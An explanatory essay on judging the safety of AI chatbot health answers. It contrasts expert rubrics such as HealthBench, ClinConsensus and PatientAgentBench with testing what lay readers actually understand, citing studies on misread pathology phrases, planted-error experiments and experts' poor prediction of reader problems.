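# Judging the safety of AI answers by what lay readers understand

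## What expert review measures and what reader testing measures

Chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, now answer questions about illness, legal rights and money. Most of the people asking are lay readers, who have no professional training in the subject. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one third of US adults used AI for health information or advice as of March 2026. Researchers mostly judge such answers by having professionals check the content. They often use an expert rubric, a list of weighted criteria that professionals write and that a person or a model then uses to score the answer. Researchers who use reader-outcome evaluation instead judge an answer by what its intended readers understand, decide or do after reading it, and they can reach the opposite conclusion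 about the same answer.

After a surgeon removes a cancerous tumour, a pathologist examines the edges of the removed tissue. If the pathologist finds no cancer cells there, the report may include the phrase "resection margins negative for cancer". This is good news about the operation, but it assumes there was a cancer to remove. Dissanayake, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, gave three mock reports to 15 adults from the waiting room of an endoscopy clinic, 13 of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. One participant, who was confident they understood the phrase, explained it as "Tumor was non-cancerous".

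No AI wrote that report, and the study's participants were not reading about their own health. But suppose a chatbot repeats the phrase when a patient asks what a report means. A pathologist would find no error in the answer, yet a patient who read it as that participant did might see no reason to go to chemotherapy or follow-up scans. This is an unsafe misunderstanding, a wrong belief that a reader takes from an answer and that would lead them to a harmful act or omission.

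### From text to outcome

Several steps separate an answer from any harm it does. The AI produces the answer, and a person reads some of it, forms a belief, and uses that belief to make a decision, which then affects their health, court case or savings. Each step can go wrong even when all the earlier ones went well, so it matters which step a researcher measures.

Mostly they take it at the text. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, sorted 286 studies by the kind of evidence each one collected. In 64.3% of them researchers assessed the chatbot's output, usually its replies to prompts or case descriptions that the researchers had written themselves. In 15.7%, people used a chatbot as the study protocol told them to. Seven studies, or 2.4%, documented use that no researcher had directed. (A study could count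 under more than one heading, and the total includes chatbots for clinicians and students, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often anyone tests lay readers.)

The terms these studies use can suggest that the researchers measured more than they did. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* has "patient-facing safety" as its primary outcome, but the researchers enrolled no patients. They scored chatbot replies to standard prompts, and they warn against treating the scores as evidence of patient outcomes.

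Lay readers may not notice a correct sentence in an answer. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten responses in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption in a patient's question. In three of the ten, the correction took up 5% of the response or less. The physicians found that material that answered the question anyway often "drowned out" such corrections. For example, a model might warn against a dangerous diet and then explain what to monitor while following it. The worry is plausible, but it is still an expert prediction about what readers will miss. Confirming it would require giving lay people the responses and asking them what they had been warned about.

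Comprehension testing measures what a reader believes after reading. Comprehension is what the reader can then correctly state, infer or apply, as shown by a test. For instance, a label comprehension study tests whether ordinary consumers understand the key messages of a drug label. Results depend partly on the reader's health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) and numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers, including risks and doses).

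Comprehension is easy to confuse with perceived understanding, which is how well readers say they understood. In an experiment for *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated chatbot answers on criteria including accuracy and potential harm, while ten lay participants rated the same answers for actionability, ease of understanding and trustworthiness. The lay ratings have some uses, but they cannot reveal a misreading, because a reader who confidently misunderstands an answer will report that it was easy to follow.

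Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants were accurate on only 48% of the terms they felt confident of knowing, but this figure may make the gap between confidence and accuracy seem clearer than it is. Participants gave no definition for another 37% of those terms, so their knowledge of these couldn't be judged. Of the confident definitions they did give, roughly three quarters were accurate. In *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair and found that more confident respondents were generally more likely to be right. Confidence is therefore some evidence of understanding, but it is a poor safeguard for a reader who is confident and wrong.

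Researchers can also record what readers decide to do. In health studies this is often a disposition, the level of care a person decides to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some teams use a simulated patient, a language model instructed to play the lay user in a test conversation. This is inexpensive but does not show how a human would have interpreted the same replies. Good performance by a model on its own also does not show that people will do well when using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found that models alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

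Outcomes are the hardest to observe. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a doctor's advice is recorded in a chart and a harmful drug leads to an adverse-event report, but only the company that runs the model can see an exchange with a commercial chatbot. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient, the patient may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation.

Even a well-documented injury may not reveal whether an AI's answer was wrong or misapplied. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to eliminate chloride from his diet. He had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, so he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later hallucinated. His physicians had no access to the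 conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. They suspected that the original statement concerned another use, such as cleaning. The report documents the outcome, including his blood bromide level, but it remains unknown whether ChatGPT gave him false dietary advice or he applied a true statement about something else to his diet.

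### Schriver's three classes of method

People who write forms, manuals and leaflets had to choose how to test them long before chatbots existed. Schriver (1989), in *Evaluating text quality*, divided the available tests into text-focused, expert-judgment-focused and reader-focused methods. Göpferich, in *Comprehensibility assessment using the Karlsruhe Comprehensibility Concept*, gives examples of each. Readability formulas are text-focused. A computer can apply one in moments, but the formula measures only certain features of vocabulary, syntax and style. In expert-judgment-focused methods, a trained person examines the text for qualities such as structure and concision. In reader-focused methods, members of the target group use the text, think aloud while working through it, answer questions about it or reproduce its content.

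An expert rubric for AI answers is an expert-judgment method, arguably even when a model does the scoring, because the criteria come from professionals. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* instead divides existing evaluation methods for medical chatbots into automatic metrics and human evaluation frameworks. This newer division obscures the difference that matters for judging safety, which is between experts and lay readers, because a cardiologist and a frightened parent would both count as human evaluators.

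One reason to distinguish expert review from reader testing, according to Schriver, is that reading a text to evaluate and revise it involves different mental processes from reading to understand it, and even experienced writers often need help detecting problems in a text. Göpferich, whose method relies on experts, accepts that it cannot replace research on readers, and regards reader-focused methods as the most reliable source on comprehensibility because comprehensibility varies with the audience. For example, a patient may not understand a phrase that is clear to a nurse.

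Reader testing has its own weaknesses. It takes a lot of time, especially with a bad draft, so Göpferich recommends that an expert fix the obvious faults first. A comprehension question covers only the passages a reader needs in order to answer it, so a test with no question about resection margins would have missed the misreading described above. Some methods also test memory along with understanding, and a participant who cannot reproduce a paragraph may have understood it while reading.

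The purpose of a test affects its design too. *Reader-focused text evaluation* distinguishes verifying, troubleshooting and choice-supporting research. For AI answers, verifying research could check whether readers understand a chatbot's answers well enough for it to be released, troubleshooting research could find the sentence that confuses them, and choice-supporting research could show which of two models explains a diagnosis better. A single pass mark might be enough for the release decision but almost no help to whoever has to fix the sentence.

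### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong understanding

An answer can be right or wrong, and a reader can understand it or misunderstand it. That gives four cases.

| | Reader understands the answer | Reader misunderstands the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | True belief; a safe act is likely | False belief; an expert sees no fault in the text |
| **Wrong answer** | False belief, taken accurately from the text | Unpredictable; the two errors may add up or cancel out |

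The pathology phrase is a correct answer that a reader misunderstood. Expert review of accuracy cannot detect this kind of misunderstanding, which is the main argument for testing readers.

The main argument against testing readers alone is that a reader can perfectly understand a false answer. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a pregnant woman that a medicine is safe for her. A researcher asks her whether, according to the answer, she may take it. She says yes and gets full marks if the answer key, the set of correct responses used to score comprehension, is based on the chatbot's text. If the key is based on the medical evidence instead, she fails, and researchers can see from her failure that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Experts usually write the key, so reader testing still relies on them.

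Readers also cannot be counted on to spot a false answer. DeVerna and colleagues note that fluent, confident prose gives users no signal that something is wrong. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about AI health information, one participant had thought some of the flawed responses were fine until the researchers pointed out the faults.

When a reader misunderstands a wrong answer, whether they then act safely is partly luck. If a chatbot wrongly describes chest pain as harmless, a reader who misses the point might still call an ambulance. That is the safe thing to do, but it doesn't show that the answer was correct or that the reader understood it.

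The line between right and wrong answers is less firm than it looks in the table. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies and found that 64.5% used subjective means as the ground truth for a successful answer. Those studies date from the first year or so of ChatGPT, but graders still face this difficulty. For example, the statement that bromide can replace chloride is true for some purposes and dangerous for others, so a grader has to decide which purpose the reader had in mind.

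### Whether to fix the answers or the misreadings

A developer with limited money might spend it on making fewer answers wrong or on making right answers harder to misread. Elementary probability gives a way to compare the two:

P(unsafe act) = P(wrong answer) × P(unsafe act given wrong answer) + P(right answer) × P(unsafe act given right answer)

In this invented example, 3% of 1,000 answers are wrong. Readers act unsafely after 60% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. For simplicity, the example also assumes that every unsafe act after a right answer comes from a misreading, so halving misreadings would lower the 8% to 4%.

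| Invented scenario, per 1,000 answers | Unsafe acts after wrong answers | Unsafe acts after right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 × 0.60 = 18 | 970 × 0.08 = 77.6 | about 96 |
| Errors cut from 3% to 1% | 10 × 0.60 = 6 | 990 × 0.08 = 79.2 | about 85 |
| Misreadings halved | 30 × 0.60 = 18 | 970 × 0.04 = 38.8 | about 57 |

Most of the unsafe acts here follow right answers because right answers are so much more common, even though a wrong answer is far more dangerous. Correcting a wrong answer doesn't always prevent an unsafe act, since readers can misread the corrected version too. If the chatbot made no errors, 80 unsafe acts would remain.

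The ranking reverses with other rates. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". That label may not mean the same as "wrong" in the formula, and the rate may differ for the questions people ask at home. But if 20% replaces the invented 3% and the other rates stay the same, the starting total is 184. Cutting errors to a third, as before, lowers it to about 115, while halving misreadings lowers it to 152. The two remedies are equally effective when about 10% of answers are wrong. At the original 3%, cutting errors would help more only if unsafe acts followed fewer than about 2.4% of right answers.

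The remedies can also interfere with each other, because clearer writing helps readers understand false answers too. If halving misreadings also raised the rate of unsafe acts after wrong answers from 60% to 70%, the total number of unsafe acts in the first example would be about 60 instead of 57, a small loss. If a fifth of the answers were wrong, the total would be 172 instead of 152, and most of the benefit of fewer misreadings would be lost.

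The formula counts a missed heart attack and a needless trip to the pharmacy as one unsafe act each, and it leaves out the cost of either remedy. A more basic problem is measuring its inputs. Experts can estimate the share of wrong answers by checking the answers, but the rates of unsafe acts depend on both the reader and the text, and wording can shift them without any change in accuracy. Gotlieb and colleagues found that 186 of their 215 respondents correctly interpreted "your blood culture was negative", while 208 correctly interpreted a plain statement that the blood test showed no infection. These figures measure only understanding. To fill in the formula, researchers would have to measure how often people act unsafely after right answers and after wrong ones. Until they do, no one can know which remedy would prevent more harm.

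## How expert rubrics score an AI answer and which errors they miss

The share of wrong answers is the quantity in that formula that experts are best placed to estimate. In medicine, expert rubrics are now the leading way to grade open-ended answers. But a rubric score isn't an error rate, and how graders calculate it determines which errors can affect it.

### How the points add up

The main example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI that mostly involve patients. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A language model grades the answer one criterion at a time, marking each as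 met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

The invented rubric below scores answers to a parent who asks what to give a six-year-old with a fever. Answer B is the same as Answer A but also suggests aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in children. Answer C is the same as Answer A but gives ten times the correct dose of paracetamol.

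| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names paracetamol or ibuprofen as an option | +7 | met | met | met |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +8 | met | met | met |
| Asks about allergies and other medicines | +5 | not met | not met | not met |
| Uses language a parent can follow | +5 | met | met | met |
| Recommends aspirin | −9 | not met | met | not met |
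| Score | | 20/25 = 0.80 | 11/25 = 0.44 | 20/25 = 0.80 |

The grader penalises the aspirin but not the overdose, because no criterion mentions the dose. Answer A would also still score 0.80 if the parent misread a correct dose. An answer that only named the right medicine in plain language would score 0.48, about the same as the answer that recommends aspirin. So readers can't tell from the total alone whether an answer is dangerous or merely incomplete.

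ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, instead gives each case 30 criteria of equal weight. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit, one that meets exactly 10 gets 1/21, and credit then rises in equal steps to full marks at 30. The cut-off is based on physicians' own answers to 285 of the cases, which met 10.19 criteria on average. Because even physicians met only about a third of the criteria, a low score may reflect a short answer more than a bad one. The benchmark has no penalty for unsafe advice; Zheng and colleagues leave adding one to future work.

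HealthBench Professional consists of 525 tasks in which a clinician wants help with a diagnosis, a document or a search for evidence. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model can answer a patient safely.

### The case for rubrics

The strongest reason to use rubrics is that they apply a physician's knowledge to every answer the grader scores. A parent who reads Answer B may have no way of knowing that aspirin is dangerous for a child, but the physician who wrote the rubric knows this and covered it in the last criterion.

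Rubrics also make it cheap to test each new model. For ClinConsensus, physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours writing each case and another 2 to 4 reviewing it, and building the dataset cost about 1.6 million yuan. But once the criteria existed, a model could grade 11 chatbots on all 2,500 cases, making 825,000 separate decisions. The results are also fairly repeatable. When Farrow and colleagues graded 1,921 pairs of answers twice, on different days, 86.9% of the pairs had the same outcome and the overall result barely changed.

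Rubric scoring depends on the grader marking criteria roughly as a physician would. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, mark the same 82,500 criteria. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages separate agreement scores for "met" and "not met" marks; 1 is perfect agreement. Across the 11 chatbots, agreement between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, with a mean of 0.772. The main grader, GPT-5.1, averaged 0.759 against the two groups, so it agreed with physicians about as well as the groups agreed with each other. A smaller model that the team had trained on physicians' marks reached 0.826.

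GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This difference matters for setting a pass mark, but less for ranking chatbots, because the two automated graders agreed on four of the top five.

The cases on which physicians disagreed often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who should avoid a drug. A physician can fill in that gap while reading and may then mark the criterion as met, even though a patient might not be able to fill it in.

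### What happens when researchers plant an error

High agreement shows that a grader applies the criteria properly, but the criteria may still leave out some kinds of error. Farrow and colleagues tested for such gaps by giving graders pairs of answers in which one was known to contain an error.

They started with MedHallu, a dataset that pairs a correct answer to a medical research question with a false but convincing one. From 1,000 pairs they kept 490, dropping those in which the correct answer made sense only alongside the study it summarised. A grader then scored both answers in each pair against the same rubric. To summarise the results they used a paired version of AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups:

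Paired AUROC = (1/N) × Σ ( 1[S(aᵢ⁺) > S(aᵢ⁻)] + ½ × 1[S(aᵢ⁺) = S(aᵢ⁻)] )

N is the number of pairs, and S(aᵢ⁺) and S(aᵢ⁻) are the scores of the correct and the false answer in pair i. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The measure is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, plus half the share of ties. A value of 1 means the correct answer scored higher in every pair, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

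Vague criteria worked badly with a weak grader. With 12 generic criteria, such as that the response be medically accurate, the smallest grader scored 0.397 on the hard pairs, so it picked the false answer more often than the correct one. With rubrics of about 29 criteria each, most naming particular facts, the same grader scored 0.736. The specific criteria supplied facts to check that the grader may have lacked.

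To confirm that the facts were responsible, the researchers removed every fact-checking criterion from the long rubrics and had GPT-4.1 grade the 195 hard pairs again. The AUROC, which counts a tie as half a win, fell from 0.792 to 0.662. With the criteria, the correct answer won 77.4% of pairs and tied in 3.6%. Without them, it won 46.7% and tied in 39%. The false answer's win rate did not change significantly, so the grader had mostly just become less able to tell the two answers apart.

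Even the better figure probably overstates how well rubrics work, because the models that wrote the long rubrics could see the research abstract that the correct answer came from. Nobody has such an abstract for an ordinary patient's question.

The team's larger experiment used existing medical benchmarks and their own rubrics: 500 HealthBench conversations, HealthBench Professional, and a sample from LiveMedBench, which draws on real cases posted online. It worked as follows:

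1. OpenAI's o3 model answered each question.
2. Two other models decided which of 13 types of medical error could plausibly occur in that answer. An error type went forward only if both agreed.
3. Another model rewrote the answer to contain one such error and left the rest alone as far as possible. It worked without reference to the rubric.
4. A program checked the size of the edit. A further model checked that the error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. An answer that failed got one more attempt.
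5. The benchmark's usual grader scored the original and the altered answer separately.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tied | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

On all three benchmarks, the error most often left the score unchanged. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because it has only about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has more than eleven. But longer rubrics don't reliably help. Within HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no better AUROC, because irrelevant criteria broke ties in either direction.

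A better grader helps a little. GPT-4.1 had reached 0.608, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.656 on a similar set of HealthBench pairs. Gemini still failed to score the altered answer lower in about 60% of pairs.

Because these errors were planted, the figures measure how often graders miss errors, not how often chatbots make them.

### Which errors go unnoticed

A tie would be harmless if the planted errors were trivial, so Farrow and colleagues asked 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) whether each change could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. Each of 117 HealthBench pairs received two independent reviews. The reviewers said yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, and both reviewers of a pair gave the same answer for 81 of the 117 pairs.

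In one pair, the original answer advised pain relief such as acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection, and the altered version suggested aspirin. Both reviewers said yes. They split over another pair, in which the model had attached an invented registry of 15,000 cases to a correct statistic about hair transplants. The physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while the doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. They disagreed only about how a patient would react to the fake evidence, a question a rubric can't settle.

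The next table compares the reviewers' judgements with the HealthBench scores for nine of the error types. Its last column shows how often a majority of three models found no question-specific criterion that dealt with the altered content. Each reviewer figure is based on only 18 reviews.

| Error added | Original scored higher | Reviews saying it could change care | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
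| Advice to wait when care is needed | 72.8% | 100% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 94.4% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 94.4% | 47% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 33.6% | 94.4% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 77.8% | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 100% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 50.0% | 95% |
| Unjustified certainty | 17.8% | 66.7% | 79% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 100% | 88% |

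Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold said it could change the patient's care, but the original answer rarely scored higher on the rubric than the version with the error. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention urgency, but it is much harder to foresee every number that a chatbot might get wrong.

Missing criteria are only part of the reason rubrics miss errors. Even among criteria that did concern the altered content, the AUROC was only 0.609. The original answer scored higher than the altered one about 22 percentage points more often than it scored lower, with many ties.

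The researchers first tried one of two remedies, writing a criterion for each of the 13 error types. The grader then flagged 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence, but only 30.8% of those with a wrong dose and 16.7% of those with a wrong threshold. When the researchers replaced invented studies with real ones published after 2024, the grader still called 29 out of 30 fabricated.

The paper's other remedy was a fact-checker that split an answer into claims and searched the web for each one. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, it picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those. This is promising, especially for doses. But the fact-checker also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and no one checked whether those claims were actually wrong.

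A high rubric score is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate, which matters when choosing between fixing answers and fixing misreadings. Anyone who took a high score as proof that few answers were wrong could underestimate the first term of the formula, most likely for doses, where a lay reader might follow the false number exactly.

### Criteria for clear communication

Many rubrics also include criteria for how an answer is written. Under one generic criterion in *When Rubrics Fail*, the response "must make sense to whoever reads it". One of the general criteria behind ClinConsensus is whether answers for lay people use understandable language and avoid unexplained jargon. The grader judges these criteria on the reader's behalf, so they don't directly test whether lay readers understand the answer.

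*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed example. This Amazon benchmark tests AI agents that answer health questions and carry out tasks such as booking appointments. A simulated patient talks to the agent for up to 15 turns, and two models then score the conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. One dimension, conversational quality, covers brevity, clarity, tone and whether the agent asks one question at a time. A conversation scores 2 on this dimension if important information is often buried in unnecessary detail. It scores 3, which is a pass, if it is "overall understandable", and 4 if it is consistently concise without being incomplete.

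Some of what this dimension measures could plausibly matter for safety. The weakest agent failed 31% of its conversations, largely because it buried medical guidance under phrases such as "You've got this". Six of the ten agents passed almost every time.

Conversational quality has little effect on the total score. Its weight is 0.9 out of 8.3, compared with 2.0 for clinical safety, because the team regards communication as a matter of convenience more than clinical risk. If an agent's conversational quality fell from 5 to 2, its overall score would drop by about a third of a point. That weighting is hard to defend if patients act on what they think an answer means.

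Vatanparvar and colleagues also compared the models' scores with those of licensed clinicians. The scores for conversational quality were within one point of each other in 93% of conversations, the highest figure for any dimension. This is a loose standard, because a 2 from the models and a 3 from the clinicians would count as agreement even though 2 is a fail and 3 is a pass. More importantly, both sets of scores reflect how clear the text seemed to raters who were not patients trying to use it.

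About 6% of the simulated patients play a "confused" person with low health literacy, but the benchmark never tests what these patients understood. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations noticed that some simulated patients used clinical jargon such as "crisis level symptoms".

A careful grader applying a clarity criterion to the phrase "resection margins negative for cancer" might object to "resection margins" as jargon but might well overlook "negative", an ordinary word that could mislead the patient. A more specific criterion would work better. For example, it could require the answer to explain that the surgeon removed a cancer and that no cancer cells were found at the edges. But a physician would write that criterion only after anticipating the misreading, and how well experts can do that is a separate question.

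## How well experts predict what lay readers will understand

The case for relying on expert review alone depends on how well experts can predict lay readers' misreadings of an answer. If they could do this well, they could write a criterion for each likely misreading, and reader testing would add little. Most of the direct evidence comes from brochures and drug leaflets and predates chatbots.

### Why knowledge gets in the way

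People tend to guess what another person knows by starting from what they know themselves and adjusting for what they have learned about that person. Nickerson (1999), in *How We Know—and Sometimes Misjudge—What Others Know*, argues that this method is useful but that people often adjust too little. A pathologist who has read "negative" as good news thousands of times would have to set that meaning aside to notice that a patient could take the word differently, and nothing in the report prompts them to do so.

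Hinds (1999), in *The Curse of Expertise*, tested whether experience makes people better or worse at predicting how beginners will do. People with different amounts of mobile phone experience predicted how long beginners would need to complete a complex task on a phone. The experts underestimated the time and were less accurate than people with moderate experience. Techniques designed to correct the underestimates barely improved the experts' predictions. In a second experiment, Hinds controlled how much expertise participants had, and those with more again predicted worse. This makes it less likely that some other difference between experts and other people explains the result. Predicting how long a task takes isn't the same as predicting a misreading, but the result suggests that the most senior specialist may not be the best person to judge whether an answer is clear.

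Doctors can overestimate the literacy even of patients they have met. For *Physician Overestimation of Patient Literacy*, Kelly and Haidet (2007) asked primary care doctors to estimate the literacy of about 100 patients, who also took a short reading test. The doctors overestimated the literacy of 54% of African American patients, 11% of white patients and 36% of patients from other groups. Part of this difference could come from the groups' test scores, since a doctor can't overestimate a patient who reads at the top level. A physician who writes a rubric for a chatbot's answer has even less to go on than these doctors did, and usually knows nothing about the reader beyond the question.

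### Predictions tested against readers

In *The evaluation of text quality*, Lentz and De Jong (1997) asked technical writers, along with experts on the subject or the audience, to predict the problems that readers had reported in a government brochure about alcohol. On average, the experts predicted less than 15% of these problems, and they listed many others that the readers had not reported. They also rarely agreed with each other. More than 70% of the predictions were made by only one expert each, according to Elling and Lentz in *De voorspellende kracht van het CCC-model*, a Dutch study of an editing checklist.

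The 15% figure probably understates how well the experts predicted the more important problems. A list of reader problems can include one person's complaint about one word, which no expert could reasonably foresee. When the researchers counted only the more important problems, two groups of ten experts found between 60% and 70% of them. But those scores are for ten people working on the same text, and a developer who asks one physician to review an answer gets only one person's predictions.

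Other studies have reported much higher success rates, from 63% to 100%. Elling and Lentz show that these studies differed in what they measured. Some gave the experts a checklist, and some reported what a whole group found instead of the average for one person. In one study, an expert was counted as successful for underlining any passage that had troubled readers, even if the expert had a different problem in mind. Under that rule, an expert who underlined "resection margins negative for cancer" because "resection" is jargon would get credit for predicting that a patient would think there had been no cancer.

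### Whether trained editors predict better

The nearest evidence gives little support for having plain-language editors judge clarity instead of clinicians, who train in medicine and not in writing. In *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), 15 technical writers tried to identify the problems in a public information brochure that 30 members of its target audience also evaluated. The writers predicted only a small share of the readers' comments and agreed little with one another.

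Elling and Lentz tested whether training improves predictions of the problems readers will have with a text. They used a leaflet for the drug cinnarizine that 30 readers had already commented on. They compared the predictions with 28 problems they had good reason to think were real. For 17 of these, readers had failed to answer a comprehension question about the passage correctly, and at least six readers had mentioned each of the other 11.

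Thirty-two advanced students of communication made the predictions. Eighteen of them first had over an hour of training in a 15-point checklist covering content, structure, wording and presentation, while the other 14 worked without it. The researchers offered a prize for the best predictor and deducted points for wrong predictions, so listing every conceivable problem was a bad strategy. On average, the trained students each found 2.1 of the 28 problems and the untrained students 2.2.

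As a group, however, the 18 trained students found 20 of the 28. They could do this because they mostly found different problems. Suppose each student had the same 7.5% chance (2.1 out of 28) of finding each problem, regardless of what the others found. The expected total for the group would then be:

28 × (1 − (1 − 0.075)¹⁸) ≈ 21

The real group did about as well as this model predicts, which suggests that it succeeded mainly because it was large. A developer could get fairly good coverage by hiring a large panel, but would then have to sort through the results. The trained group also listed 110 problems that were not among the 28. Some of these may have troubled a reader too, but language specialists judged a sample of the extra problems from both groups, and the average scores were below 5 out of 10.

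The students were not professional editors, and the checklist was not specific to drug leaflets. Elling and Lentz accept that much more intensive training, with criteria for each type of document, might make experts agree more. None of these studies compared editors with clinicians on the same text, so editors may still predict better than clinicians. But the technical writers in the earlier studies had relevant professional experience and still missed most of what readers reported.

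An editor can also improve a text without knowing exactly where readers will go wrong. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026), language models edited physicians' answers in this way, and patients preferred the rewritten versions for their clarity and emotional tone. This gives some support to editing as a remedy, but it doesn't show that the patients understood more or that an editor could certify an answer as safe without testing it.

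### How broadly people read a research finding

In the studies so far, experts knew they were looking for problems. Problems are harder to spot when a sentence seems clear to everyone but readers understand it differently. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic, a statement about a whole category without a limiting word such as "some" or "most". Scientists often use generics to report findings, and so do chatbots when they summarise research.

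*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how 192 lay people, 240 experts and two language models interpreted generic sentences. The experts had postgraduate or professional degrees and included 136 people in psychology and 65 in biomedicine. The models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, each gave 50 sets of responses.

The material consisted of 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, each in three versions:

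- generic, as in "statins reduce" the risk of heart attacks and similar events;
- past tense, as in "statins reduced" the risk;
- hedged, with "might" or "the study suggests that".

Each person saw all 18 conclusions, six in each wording, and the wording of each conclusion varied from person to person. They rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 on how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people. They also rated its credibility and its impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about the finding, share it or use it in their thinking.

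The table shows how far each group's ratings of how widely the findings applied were above or below lay people's. The past-tense and hedged figures are sums of the separate effects that Peters and colleagues report.

| Difference from lay people, in points | Generic | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.81 | −0.49 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.72 | −0.60 |
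| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.55 |

Lay people's and specialists' ratings of generics differed by a third to a half of a point on a five-point scale, a modest difference similar to the variation among individual raters. Lay people also rated generics as more credible, by 0.22 points compared with psychologists and 0.24 points compared with biomedical researchers. Psychologists rated the impact of generics 0.17 points lower than lay people did, but biomedical researchers' impact ratings did not differ reliably from lay people's.

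Of the 192 lay readers, 179 had a bachelor's degree, so the study provides little evidence about how people with less schooling read these sentences.

Readers interpret a generic broadly because it doesn't specify how many people it covers. Someone who has never worked on a drug trial has little reason to think of limits that the sentence doesn't mention, but a biomedical researcher knows that a trial enrols particular patients and that a later trial may not repeat the result. Experts with advanced degrees in other fields did not differ reliably from lay people, so knowledge of the field may matter more than general education. But the sample included only 39 of these experts, too few to rule out a difference.

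Specialists may read generic sentences more narrowly because they notice that these sentences are broader than a study can support, and rate them lower for it. The results in Peters and colleagues fit this explanation better than the alternative they considered, that specialists mentally add the missing limits. If specialists did that, they should rate generic and qualified sentences much alike, but psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished more sharply than lay people between generic and past-tense wording.

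Changing "reduce" to "reduced" made specialists read the sentence much more narrowly, but lay people still thought it applied widely. An expert reviewer who asked for the past tense could therefore believe that the sentence now had the right limits, even though many lay readers had barely changed their minds. Stating which patients were in the trial might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

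The two language models read generics more broadly than lay people did and rated them as much more credible, by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek. When the researchers asked which wording would best report a treatment result, 64% of the people who chose one preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, and in one explanation it wrote that hedging could make the message harder for non-experts to interpret. If a model with this preference graded answers for clarity, it might well reward the sentences that lay readers interpret too broadly, but the researchers did not test the models as graders.

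These differences don't measure misreading, because there is no answer key for how widely each finding applies, and the broader reading may sometimes be more accurate. DeepSeek often justified its high ratings by citing other research on the same point. The participants also saw each sentence without surrounding text, and some may have rated how much the sentence claimed while others rated how much of it they believed. Peters and colleagues did not ask the experts to predict the lay ratings, but they cite earlier research on video games in which experts failed to adjust their generalisations for novices. A physician who checks an answer by how they themselves understand it could likewise fail to allow for lay readers.

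### When patients and physicians rate AI answers

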